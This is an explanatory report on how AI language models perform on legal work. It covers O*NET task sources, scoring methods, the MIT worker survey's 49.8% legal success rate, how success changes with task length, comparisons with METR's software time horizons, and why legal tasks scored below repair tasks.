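# How well AI does legal work, and what that means for automating professional services

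## What it means for AI to succeed at a legal task

Legal work means interpreting the law and applying it to the affairs of particular people, companies and governments. Most of it produces text, such as research memos, contracts, court filings and letters of advice. Language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text in reply to a prompt, can write any of these documents in minutes. It is harder to establish how often the documents are good enough to use. A success rate is the share of outputs that meet a stated standard. It depends on what researchers count as a task and which standard they choose, so the same memo can be a success in one study and a failure in another.

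### The work and the people who do it

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Lawyers* describes the job as advising and representing clients. In practice, this involves about six activities. Lawyers research the law by finding the statutes and court decisions that bear on a client's problem and working out whether they apply to the client's facts. They draft contracts, wills and lawsuits, and review documents that someone else drafted. They also advise clients, negotiate settlements and deal terms, and, if they are litigators, argue in court.

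Lawyers held about 864,800 jobs in the United States in 2024. Roughly half were in legal services, and the rest included self-employed, government and in-house corporate lawyers. Becoming a lawyer usually takes seven years of study after high school, plus a state license. New lawyers tend to join firms as associates and work in teams with more experienced colleagues. Some later become partners, who own part of the firm.

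People other than practicing lawyers also do plenty of legal work. Paralegals organize files, research the law and draft documents. Their work overlaps a good deal with that of associates, but the median paralegal earned $62,890 in May 2025 and the median lawyer $159,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Judges oversee cases. Judicial law clerks, often recent graduates, work for a judge for a year or two and may do so without a license. Mediators and arbitrators help settle disputes outside the courts, and court reporters make word-for-word transcripts of trials.

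### From an occupation to something a person can grade

Researchers who want to test AI on this work need a list of tasks, and most of the studies discussed here take theirs from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. It covers 923 occupations in detail and holds more than 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. The department collects the data from surveys of workers and, for some occupations, from experts.

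O\*NET sorts occupations into broad job families. The O\*NET Code Connector lists nine occupations in the Legal family: lawyers, judicial law clerks, judges, administrative law judges, arbitrators and mediators, paralegals, court reporters, title examiners (who search property records) and a residual category of support workers. A figure for "legal tasks" that uses this grouping therefore averages over much more than lawyers' work, though it leaves out legal secretaries.

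O\*NET OnLine describes lawyers' tasks in short statements, such as "Analyze the probable outcomes of cases, using knowledge of legal precedents." Another single task covers drafting and reviewing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. O\*NET classifies some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental. On the career site VAView, which republishes the data, negotiating contracts is a core task for lawyers, while presenting cases to judges and juries is supplemental.

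A task statement that covers both a one-page lease and a patent application is too broad to grade an answer against, so researchers write task instances, which are concrete examples that a model or a person can complete. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the MIT survey of workers, used scenarios of about 150 words. Each had to contain every fact needed for the answer, and workers from the occupation confirmed that it was realistic and representative before they graded any answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used larger tasks. Professionals turned their own past work into requests and attached up to 38 reference files to each.

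Both designs give the model the facts, which a practicing lawyer has to gather by interviewing the client, tracking down a missing page of the lease, or noticing that two witnesses disagree. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they could not represent tasks that depend on repeated exchanges with other people, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out work that involves communication between individuals. The tests therefore mostly exclude negotiation and court appearances, and measure something closer to legal writing than to legal practice.

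### Automation and augmentation

From here on, automation means that someone uses the model's output without further work, and augmentation means that a person uses it after editing or completing it. Mertens and colleagues build this distinction into their grading scale, where "useful with edits" counts as augmentation and "usable as delivered" as potential automation.

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models, defines automation differently. Automation means that the user delegates a complete task, and augmentation means that the user learns from the model or goes back and forth with it. By that measure, Anthropic found augmentation in just over half of conversations on its chat site, while automation dominated among requests through its programming interface. These figures don't measure the quality of the results, since a person can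 delegate a whole contract and get back something worthless.

Some legal work is hard to classify as automated or not. If a partner spends forty minutes closely reading a model's memo and signs it unchanged, the work counts as automation on the MIT scale because nobody edited the memo, even though the review took up the partner's time.

### Four ways to score one memo

Suppose a client slipped on a wet supermarket floor and broke a wrist, and a partner wants a memo on whether to sue. A model writes one that gets nine points right, including the store's duty of care, the client's share of the blame and the evidence to preserve, but it omits the filing deadline. A client who misses that deadline usually loses the claim, however strong it is.

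One way to score the memo is to ask an experienced worker to rate it. Raters in the MIT survey judged how a hypothetical manager would view each response, on a scale from 1 to 9. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the response needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 mean it is useful with edits. A 7 means it is minimally sufficient without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's output, and a 9 means it is better. The headline success rate is the share of responses that score 7 or above. A rater who notices the missing deadline would probably give the memo a 5 or 6, which counts as success for augmentation but not for automation. A rater who doesn't notice it might well give an 8. Omissions carry this risk because nothing on the page is wrong.

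In a blind comparison, an expert reads the model's memo and a professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins (some reports also count ties). The result depends on how good the professional's memo is. If the model's memo omits a deadline, it should lose to a professional's memo that includes it. But if the professional also forgot the deadline, or wrote a muddled memo, the model's memo can win, and this counts as a success even though neither memo was safe to rely on.

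GDPval works this way. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took graders more than an hour on average, and that human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The blinding was also slightly imperfect, because some outputs contained clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

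A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria that experts write in advance. Suppose the rubric for this memo has ten criteria, one for each point the memo should cover, and the memo misses only the deadline. With partial credit and equal weights, it scores 90%. But the experts choose the weights, and if they give the deadline six points and the other nine criteria one point each, the same memo gets 9 out of 15, or 60%.

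The strictest method uses the same list but counts an output as a success only if it meets every criterion, so the memo fails. The share of tasks that pass is the all-pass rate, which can be very low even for a model that does well on partial credit. If a model meets each criterion with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent, it meets all ten with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With twenty criteria, the probability is about 12%. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that misreads the question will miss several criteria at once, so actual all-pass rates should be somewhat higher than these figures.

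A reader can't calculate a model's all-pass rate from its average partial-credit score, or the reverse. If a hundred memos average 90% on partial credit, every memo could be missing something, for an all-pass rate of zero, or ninety could be perfect and ten blank, for an all-pass rate of 90%. A firm would treat these two models very differently.

The right standard depends on who reads the memo next. A partner who always works out the filing date personally loses almost nothing from its omission and gains nine points of research, but a client with no lawyer who relies on the same memo could lose the claim.

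### Why the clock runs on human time

Studies of AI at work also report task duration, meaning the time an experienced person would need. The model's own time is not very informative, as it may take about the same few minutes to write a two-page letter as to summarize a long contract. Human time puts jobs as different as drafting a will and scheduling a repair crew on a common scale, and it can be converted into money. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each GDPval task by multiplying the estimated hours, seven on average, by the median hourly wage in the occupation.

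The time estimates come from people, so they are noisy. Workers in the MIT survey reported a median of 2.75 hours per task instance, with a tenth of instances at half an hour or less and a tenth at 25 hours or more. Duration is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Checking four hundred leases for the same clause is easy but takes days, while a specialist may need only ten minutes to answer a jurisdictional question that most lawyers could not.

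Task durations are also hard to compare across studies. Anthropic compared results for one of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a benchmark from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours. In Anthropic's own usage data, it reached the same success rate at around 3.5 hours for requests through the programming interface and around 19 hours on the chat site. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to users breaking a long job into smaller steps and correcting the model as they go, so the 19-hour figure reflects users and the model working together.

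### The forecasts of 2023

Before anyone had graded much of AI's legal work, three studies from March 2023 put law among the fields that language models would affect most. All three used O\*NET to estimate "exposure", or roughly how much of a job the technology could affect.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, worked from 52 human abilities, such as inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. A crowdsourced survey supplied a score for how closely language modeling relates to each ability. The exposure of an occupation *k* is then a weighted average,

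$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

where $A_j$ is the score of ability *j*, and $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ are its prevalence and importance in the occupation. Legal services came first of all industries. Judges and law professors made the top twenty occupations, though practicing lawyers did not. The economists chose the word "exposure" to stay neutral on whether AI would replace workers or help them. No model output enters the formula anywhere, so a model that wrote terrible briefs would have left the ranking unchanged.

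*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks, which has become the most repeated number in the debate. The paper's estimates were 46% for office and administrative support and 4% for installation, maintenance and repair. It classified 13 of 39 O\*NET work activities as open to automation, and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale but could not automate mainly physical or outdoor jobs.

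Journalists then disagreed about what the 44% was a percentage of. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2023) compared the coverage and found that Law.com applied the figure to legal tasks, the *Observer* to legal positions and the *New York Times* to legal work. The economists had added to the confusion by writing of "work tasks" in their text and "employment" in the title of the chart. Their rule of thumb was that AI would likely replace only jobs with at least half of their weighted tasks exposed, which came to 7% of US employment.

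Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, gave the most precise definition. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, either alone or with software that developers might build around it. Human labelers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied this test to O\*NET's tasks and activities. With the possible software included, GPT-4 labeled every task of legal secretaries as exposed. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including motorcycle mechanics, tire repairers and power-line installers. The paper acknowledges that the human labelers knew language models well but were mostly unfamiliar with the occupations. It also notes that much in law depends on whether legal professionals can trust a model's output without going back to the original documents.

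The 2023 exposure scores have been a good guide to where people would try AI, but a weaker guide to how much they would use it. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's research, 68% of Claude use falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated fully exposed, and 3% on tasks they had rated unexposed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found that actual use in most sectors was a fraction of what AI could in theory cover, and that law was among the fields where AI could in theory cover most tasks.

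Mertens and colleagues kept exposure as a filter. They used GPT-4 to select the O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which removes purely physical work. Workers then graded real model output on a sample of the remaining tasks. The Goldman order reversed on these tasks. Legal work ranked last of 22 job families, with 49.8% of output acceptable without edits, and installation, maintenance and repair ranked first, with 69.0%.

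## The MIT survey: what workers said about AI output on legal tasks

The 49.8% figure is a by-product of a study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group on computing and the economy. They wanted to know whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. In the sudden case, which they call a crashing wave, models nearly always fail at day-long tasks one year and nearly always complete them soon afterwards. In the gradual case, a rising tide, models improve by similar amounts on short and long tasks, so workers can see the change coming. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed success rates for thousands of tasks of known length, and they used the same data to calculate the rate for each job family.

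The researchers published a first version of the paper in March 2026, with about 17,000 ratings, and a larger one in July, with 60,845. Funding came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a technology company not named in the paper.

### From O\*NET tasks to short scenarios

The researchers began with 18,786 O\*NET tasks. GPT-4 judged that a text-only model could save a worker of average skill at least 10% of the time on 11,768 of them (62.6%), and the researchers kept those. Eloundou and colleagues had required a saving of at least 50%. The lower threshold lets in tasks that are only partly writing, such as a repair job with some paperwork.

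GPT-5 then wrote six scenarios for each task. The researchers instructed it to make each one a single situation that was hard enough for an experienced worker. GPT-5 also vetted the scenarios and rejected any that required something other than text, relied on missing information or covered too little of the original task. It had up to ten attempts to write a replacement. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which this didn't produce enough valid scenarios.

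Two of their examples show how much the scenarios vary. In a five-minute task, a restaurant's payment system has failed and the worker must write three checks for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and different tax rates for food and alcohol. In a week-long task, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, on a budget of $150,000.

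Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote the answers, with five models answering each scenario. All of them received the same prompt, ran on default settings and had to stay within 700 words. The cap kept the reading manageable for graders, but it also means that a model succeeds at a week-long task like the leadership program if the grader accepts a 700-word outline. A specialist who spent a week on the program would produce far more.

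GPT-5 wrote and checked the scenarios, and was also one of the models that answered them. It's hard to know whether this gave it an advantage.

### Who graded the answers

The graders came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. They had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader picked a task from a list for that occupation, approved the scenario and scored the five answers without knowing that AI had written them. Nearly all graders estimated how long the task would take only after reading the answers.

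A new associate or a recently hired paralegal could meet the survey's six-month experience requirement, and either might miss a problem that a partner would spot. Some errors are easy to catch without much experience. On the restaurant scenario, one model charged two checks $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. But an out-of-date precedent in a legal memo looks just like a good one unless the reader knows the case law. Inexperienced graders therefore probably raise the legal success rate, though the survey has no panel of senior lawyers to compare them with.

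The researchers also discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. They excluded the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one of four attention checks, which test whether a participant is reading the questions. They also removed people who gave nearly the same score to everything, reported implausible task times, rushed through the pages or contradicted themselves. An exclusion rate this high suggests careful cleaning, but also a noisy pool of participants. About two in five of the remaining ratings come from people who failed exactly one attention check. These people accepted about the same share of answers as those who failed none, and the relationship between success and task length was almost identical in the two groups.

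The final dataset covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 task instances. One participant scored all five answers to each instance, so the survey, unlike GDPval, can't show how often two graders would agree on the same answer.

Across all tasks and models, 60.0% of answers scored 7 or more, which counted as minimally sufficient. The average score was 6.92, just below this cutoff, so the rate is sensitive to where the cutoff is set. Accepting only work at least as good as an average employee's (8 or more) would lower the rate to 49.7%. Only 27.0% of answers scored a 9.

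### How success changes with task length

Mertens and colleagues model the relationship between success and task length with a logistic curve:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \log_{10} T), \qquad \Lambda(z) = \frac{e^z}{1 + e^z}$$

Here *T* is the task duration, and the function Λ turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets the overall level of success. The success-duration slope β is the change in the log-odds of success when the task takes ten times as long. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

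For all tasks and models pooled together, β is -0.27, so a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. Starting from a success rate of 60%, the log-odds fall from about 0.41 to 0.14, and the success rate drops about 6.6 percentage points to 53.4%. With α at 1.02 and *T* in minutes, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for a task of an hour and forty minutes, and 55% for one of about 17 hours.

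The estimated slope varies somewhat with the method. It shrinks to -0.17 when the researchers compare tasks only within the same occupation. It is -0.36 among the earliest ratings, when every participant saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and -0.24 among the later ones, when the order was random. All of these slopes are shallow, which the researchers read as evidence for a rising tide.

The paper also offers a theory of what the slope measures. Suppose a task contains a number of critical steps, *N*, and one fatal mistake in any of them ruins the result. Suppose also that this number grows with task duration:

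$$N = N_0 T^{\gamma}$$

The parameter γ is larger when longer tasks contain many more steps that all have to go right. The number of steps a model completes before its first fatal mistake varies between attempts, with a spread of σ. The model succeeds if it completes all *N* steps, which gives the logistic curve above with β = -γ/σ.

Legal work includes examples of both flat and steep slopes. Reviewing forty leases takes ten times as long as reviewing four, but a mistake in reviewing one lease doesn't affect the others. In a damages calculation where each line depends on the line above, an early mistake carries through to the total, and a longer calculation has more places to make one. If most long legal tasks are like the lease review, the slope for law should be close to zero. Mertens and colleagues say their results don't depend on this theory.

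In about half of the 22 job families, success falls with task length by a statistically significant amount, with slopes between -0.14 and -0.39. In the rest, including legal work and repair work, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The legal and repair figures

The two versions of the paper give different figures for these two job families, partly because the samples grew so much.

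| Job family | Version | Ratings | Success rate (7 or more) | Slope (standard error) | 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | March 2026 | 250 | 46.8% | -0.04 (0.32) | -0.67 to 0.59 |
| Legal | July 2026 | 600 | 49.8% | 0.07 (0.20) | -0.32 to 0.46 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | March 2026 | 120 | 72.5% | -0.13 (0.58) | -1.27 to 1.01 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | July 2026 | 920 | 69.0% | 0.06 (0.19) | -0.31 to 0.43 |

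Legal work ranked last and repair work first in both versions, but the gap between them shrank from about 26 points to 19. The March figure for repair work was likely to change because it came from 120 ratings, covering only about 24 scenarios with five answers each.

The legal sample is small. Its 600 ratings make up about 1% of the survey and cover roughly 120 scenarios, for occupations from judges to paralegals. If the ratings were independent, the 49.8% would have a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. They aren't, because each participant scored five answers to the same scenario and a harsh grader may mark down all five. In the extreme case where every participant gave all five answers the same verdict, the margin would be about nine points.

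Under the same extreme assumption, the repair figure has a margin of error of about seven points. The gap between the two families would then be 19 points, give or take 11, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. Law's place at the bottom of the list is less certain, because in the March data the next-lowest family (life, physical and social science) was only five points higher.

Legal tasks took an average of 10.1 hours in the July data, close to the survey-wide average of 10.6 hours, while repair tasks took 5.1 hours. This difference in length explains little of the gap in success rates, because at the pooled slope, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points.

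The legal slope of 0.07 would mean that models do very slightly better on longer legal tasks, but its interval runs from -0.32 to 0.46, which includes both zero and the pooled slope of -0.27. If models succeed on 50% of legal tasks of a given length, the data are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 42% to 61% on legal tasks ten times as long. The estimate was slightly negative in March and slightly positive in July, as one would expect of a noisy number close to zero.

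The interval does rule out a steep decline. The best-known measurements of AI and task length come from software, where longer tasks are much harder for models.

### Why software tasks give a steeper curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models on 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers used the time of those who succeeded as the task's duration. Computer programs scored the results. For each model, the researchers then fitted a logistic curve

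$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Lambda\big(b\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where *t* is the task's duration and *b* is the steepness of the curve. The remaining parameter, *h*, is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is exactly 50%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

Mertens and colleagues put the slope in this data at -1.08, four times as steep as in their own. At that slope, if AI succeeds on 60% of software tasks of a given length, it would succeed on only about 34% of tasks that take ten times as long. That is a drop of 26 points, compared with 6.6 at the slope in their own data. Curves for individual models look steeper still. Kwa and colleagues report that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it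 succeeds 50% of the time, which implies a slope of roughly -2 for a single model.

The very short tasks that Kwa and colleagues included seem to explain only part of the difference. Some last only seconds, and recent models almost always get them right, but when Mertens and colleagues refitted the software data without the shortest tasks, the slope only flattened to -0.99. Pooling 41 models of very different ability doesn't seem to explain the survey's flatter curve either, because the curves for individual models were no steeper overall.

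The nature of the tasks may be a more important explanation, according to the MIT paper. A typical software task requires one definite result, such as finding a subtle bug, and a program can check whether the bug is gone. Most of the survey's tasks have many acceptable answers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new measurements, also describes its tasks as "cleaner" than paid work, since most jobs involve other people and goals that an algorithm can't score. It adds that performance drops substantially when people judge AI work as a whole rather than with automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer tests. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. These findings show that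 scoring method and type of task affect how often models succeed, but they don't show that either one changes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The survey's design could also have flattened the curve. A 700-word plan with one weak paragraph may still get a 7, whereas a program with one broken function fails its tests. Graders also read about the same amount of text whether the task takes ten minutes or a week, so a model has no more chances to make a mistake on the long one. A legal version of the software test would require a complete 80-page merger agreement and fail it for a single cross-reference to the wrong clause. The success-duration slope on that test might well be much steeper than 0.07.

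#### Could the workers have misjudged the task times?

Random errors in reported task duration make the slope of success rate against duration look flatter than it is. If long tasks are much harder, but people report some of them as short and some short tasks as long, each group contains a mixture and the two success rates move closer together.

Mertens and colleagues tested how large the errors in reported task durations would have to be to flatten the slope to -0.27. They assumed that the true slope was -1.08, as in the software data, added random errors to the durations of their 60,845 ratings, and re-estimated the slope, repeating this 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to -0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. Half of the participants would have to be off by more than that, reporting a two-hour task as taking less than 22 minutes or more than 11 hours.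 Mertens and colleagues consider errors that large implausible.

That is probably right for simple misremembering, but people can also mean different things by "how long a task takes". On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A paralegal who drafts the same lease every week and a new hire who has never seen one could differ by a similar factor. This would flatten the slope somewhat if participants had different kinds of worker in mind, but not if they all had the same kind in mind, because all the durations would then shift by the same proportion. It would take a good deal of variation among participants to account for the whole difference.

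Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical analysis of METR's data, finds that difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes.

#### Time horizons are not very informative for flat curves

A time horizon summarizes a curve well only if the curve is steep. In the March version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the leading models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally sufficient work. When they raised the standard by one point on the scale, to average quality, the horizon fell to nine minutes.

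The problem is clearer in the July version. Its coefficients imply that a leading model released in August 2025 would have a 50% success rate on tasks of more than 1,000 hours, far longer than any in the data, but would reach 80% only on tasks of two to three minutes. This is not good evidence that the model could do half of all six-month projects.

The horizon's growth rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. The July paper finds that the task duration at which leading models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with about seven months in Kwa and colleagues' data. But the curve is so flat that a small improvement in the success rate lengthens the horizon considerably. The authors warn about this and prefer to track the success rate at a fixed duration.

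METR's horizons for the newest models are uncertain for a different reason, which is that its tests contain relatively few tasks these models can't complete. METR (2026) said in January that this was true even of its enlarged set of tasks, and it has since labeled estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

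### Why 49.8% doesn't describe current models

The legal success rate is an average over all 41 models in the survey, many of which were never among the best. Twenty-one have 100 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size), and the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has about one billion. Sixteen came out before 2025, including two versions of Llama 2 from 2023. A law firm choosing a model today would not consider these small or older models.

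Across all job families, larger and newer models had clearly higher success rates. For a task of the survey's median length, 2.75 hours, the July regressions imply a success rate of about 64% for large models and 56% for small ones, and about 64% for models from 2025 and 55% for older ones. The advantage of newer models was about the same on long tasks as on short ones, which is the rising-tide pattern, while the advantage of larger models was greatest on short tasks.

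To measure the trend, Mertens and colleagues added each model's release date to the formula:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Lambda(\alpha + \delta R + \beta \log_{10} T)$$

*R* is the release date in years since January 2023, and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. The estimate of δ is 0.41 when only the leading models of each quarter are included. At that rate, the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

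The paper's tables don't give a legal success rate for newer models alone. An appendix chart compares old and new models on the same tasks, by job family. According to its caption, most families improved by a similar amount, though the gain could vary with the structure of the tasks. This is some reason to expect improvement in law too, but the chart's general pattern doesn't measure it.

Suppose that legal tasks improve at the general rate of 0.41 log-odds a year. Starting from 50%, which is log-odds of zero, the success rate would rise to about 60% after one year, 69% after two and 77% after three. Repair tasks are at about 69% in the survey now. The yearly gains in percentage points shrink as the success rate gets closer to 100%.

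This calculation mixes two groups of models. The 50% is an average over all 41, while the yearly gain comes only from the leading models, which started from a higher level. For a median-length task, the formula gives a leading model from August 2025 a success rate of about 70%, compared with 60% for the survey as a whole. If leading models had the same advantage on legal tasks, their success rate would already have been about 60% in August 2025. The survey included no models released after that month, so any figure for December 2026 models is an extrapolation.

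### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues extend the same trend and estimate that by 2030 leading models will complete most of the survey's tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average employee's and 78% to 91% for work better than that. For a median-length task, the formula gives about 93% at the start of 2030. The paper's March version projected 80% to 95% by 2029.

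The authors describe these figures as an upper bound. They assume that AI keeps improving at the pace of 2024 and 2025, but give several reasons it might slow down. Developers have already increased the computing power behind leading models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Better algorithms may be arriving more slowly, and computer chips are approaching physical limits.

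The shape of the curve is another source of uncertainty. Most of the survey's data lie between success rates of 40% and 70%, where several kinds of curve look nearly the same, but the curves can diverge as rates approach 100%. The researchers tried one alternative, the complementary log-log curve, and got similar projections.

Even if the trend holds, a high success rate doesn't mean that firms could hand over the same share of their tasks to AI. Mertens, quoted in Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, makes this point about the current rates because the models received all the information they needed, while workplace records may be incomplete or restricted. The researchers add that the survey probably over-represents occupations whose workers are easy to recruit. If the others are also harder to automate, the overall success rates are too high.

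The projection covers all the survey's tasks together, and legal tasks start from a lower success rate. At 0.41 log-odds a year, a success rate of 50% would take almost five years to reach 88%, the bottom of the projected range, and about eight and a half years to reach 97%. In the March version, Mertens and colleagues said that success rates close to 100% may still take years, so widespread automation may be some way off in fields with little tolerance for error.

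## Why legal tasks scored below installation and repair tasks

Mertens and colleagues report the 19-point gap between legal and repair tasks but don't explain it. According to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026), models do worst in law because the work needs precision, judgment and strategic guidance, and best in repair because they can automate the administrative side of manual jobs, such as troubleshooting and documentation. Both reasons are plausible, but the survey didn't test either. Given its published figures, chance and task length are poor explanations, and most of the gap seems to have little to do with law in particular.

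### Chance and task length

In the worst case, a grader's five ratings carry no more information than one, which leaves about 120 independent ratings for law and 184 for repair. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.498 \times 0.502}{120} + \frac{0.690 \times 0.310}{184}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 19.2 points plus or minus 11.2, which is roughly 8 to 30 points.

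This calculation tends to overstate the gap slightly, because law and repair are the lowest and highest of 22 job families, and the lowest family in a sample is often there partly through bad luck and the highest partly through good luck. The two versions of the paper allow a check, because law and repair were already at the two ends in March. If the July data include all the March ratings, subtracting those leaves the 350 legal and 800 repair ratings that came in later. In this newer batch, legal answers succeeded about 52% of the time and repair answers about 68.5%, a gap of 16.5 points with a worst-case interval of roughly 3 to 30. The gap is probably real but a little smaller than 19 points.

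Law's last-place rank is much less certain. Life, physical and social science, the next-lowest family, had a success rate of 54.8%. That is within law's worst-case interval of 41% to 59%, so a new sample could easily reverse the two.

Task length explains very little of the gap between legal and repair tasks. Legal tasks took about twice as long on average, which accounts for only about 2 percentage points at the pooled slope. At that slope, legal tasks would have to take about a thousand times as long as repair tasks to account for the whole gap, which is 0.81 in log-odds. Even at the much steeper slope of -1.08 from the software data, the twofold difference in length would explain only about 7 points.

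The slopes within the two families point the same way. They are 0.07 for law and 0.06 for repair, so the two fitted curves are nearly parallel and the gap is about the same at every task length. In the theory of coupled steps that Mertens and colleagues offer, a model succeeds if it gets through every critical step without a fatal mistake, and the height of the curve for a field *d* is

$$\alpha_d = \frac{\eta + \nu_d - \log_{10} N_{0d}}{\sigma}$$

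Here η is how many critical steps a model can typically complete (on a log scale), ν<sub>d</sub> is how much better or worse models do in that field, N<sub>0d</sub> is the baseline number of critical steps in the field's tasks, and σ is the spread between attempts.

Two fields with parallel curves differ in this intercept, so whatever lowers the legal score has to affect short tasks about as much as long ones. Legal answers might contain more points where an error can ruin them, whatever their length (a larger N<sub>0d</sub>), or models might know less about law than about repair paperwork (a smaller ν<sub>d</sub>). If models lost track of long legal arguments, the legal curve would slope downward. The data show no such decline, although the sample is too small to exclude a moderate one.

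The theory has no term for the graders. If legal graders were stricter, the effect would appear in ν<sub>d</sub> and be indistinguishable from that of a weaker model.

### What remained of repair work after the screen

GPT-4 screened the tasks, keeping only those where a text-only model could save some of a worker's time. Its prompt gave "hands-on equipment repair" as an example of a task that should fail. In the March version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues report that 85% of legal tasks passed, but only 29% of installation, maintenance and repair tasks did.

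O\*NET OnLine's *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics* includes "Repair, reline, replace, and adjust brakes", which a text-only model can hardly speed up, and "Estimate costs of vehicle repair", which it can. For people who repair home entertainment equipment, O\*NET OnLine lists taking equipment apart and replacing worn components with hand tools and soldering irons. It also lists keeping records of work orders, computing estimates for labor and materials, and teaching customers to use the equipment safely. Of these tasks, only the record keeping, estimating and teaching are a natural fit for the survey.

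In law, the main work passes the screen easily because it is text. O\*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 23-1011.00 — Lawyers* includes preparing briefs and opinions and filing appeals. O\*NET OnLine also lists studying statutes, decisions and regulations to work out what they mean for a case. The legal family does include clerical tasks that resemble a repair shop's paperwork, such as a title examiner's summaries of recorded mortgages, but these are in addition to the briefs and opinions.

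A second filter made it difficult for physical repair tasks to enter the survey as writing tasks. GPT-5 estimated how much of the original task each scenario covered, and its instructions included a cautionary example about home health aides, in which writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of the task of helping them eat. By the same logic, a scenario that asked for written instructions on relining brakes should have failed the filter.

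The 69.0% therefore measures success on the paperwork of repair jobs, and it is not evidence that AI can repair machines better than it can practice law. If every task that failed the screen counted as a failure for the model, the success rate would be roughly 42% for law (85% of 49.8%) and 20% for repair (29% of 69.0%), which would put law ahead of repair.

That calculation treats all tasks as equally important, which probably makes AI look better at repair than it is. Share of tasks can differ greatly from share of working time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) illustrates this with forest and conservation workers. AI could substantially affect 29% of their tasks, but these take up only about 4% of their working time, because most of the day goes to jobs like felling trees and operating bulldozers. For actuaries, the figures are 37% of tasks and 89% of working time. Mechanics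 are presumably more like forest workers than actuaries.

Indexes that count physical tasks also rank the families differently. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 O\*NET tasks using Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is often easier for computers than the perception and movement people manage without thinking. Management, engineering and science occupations ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

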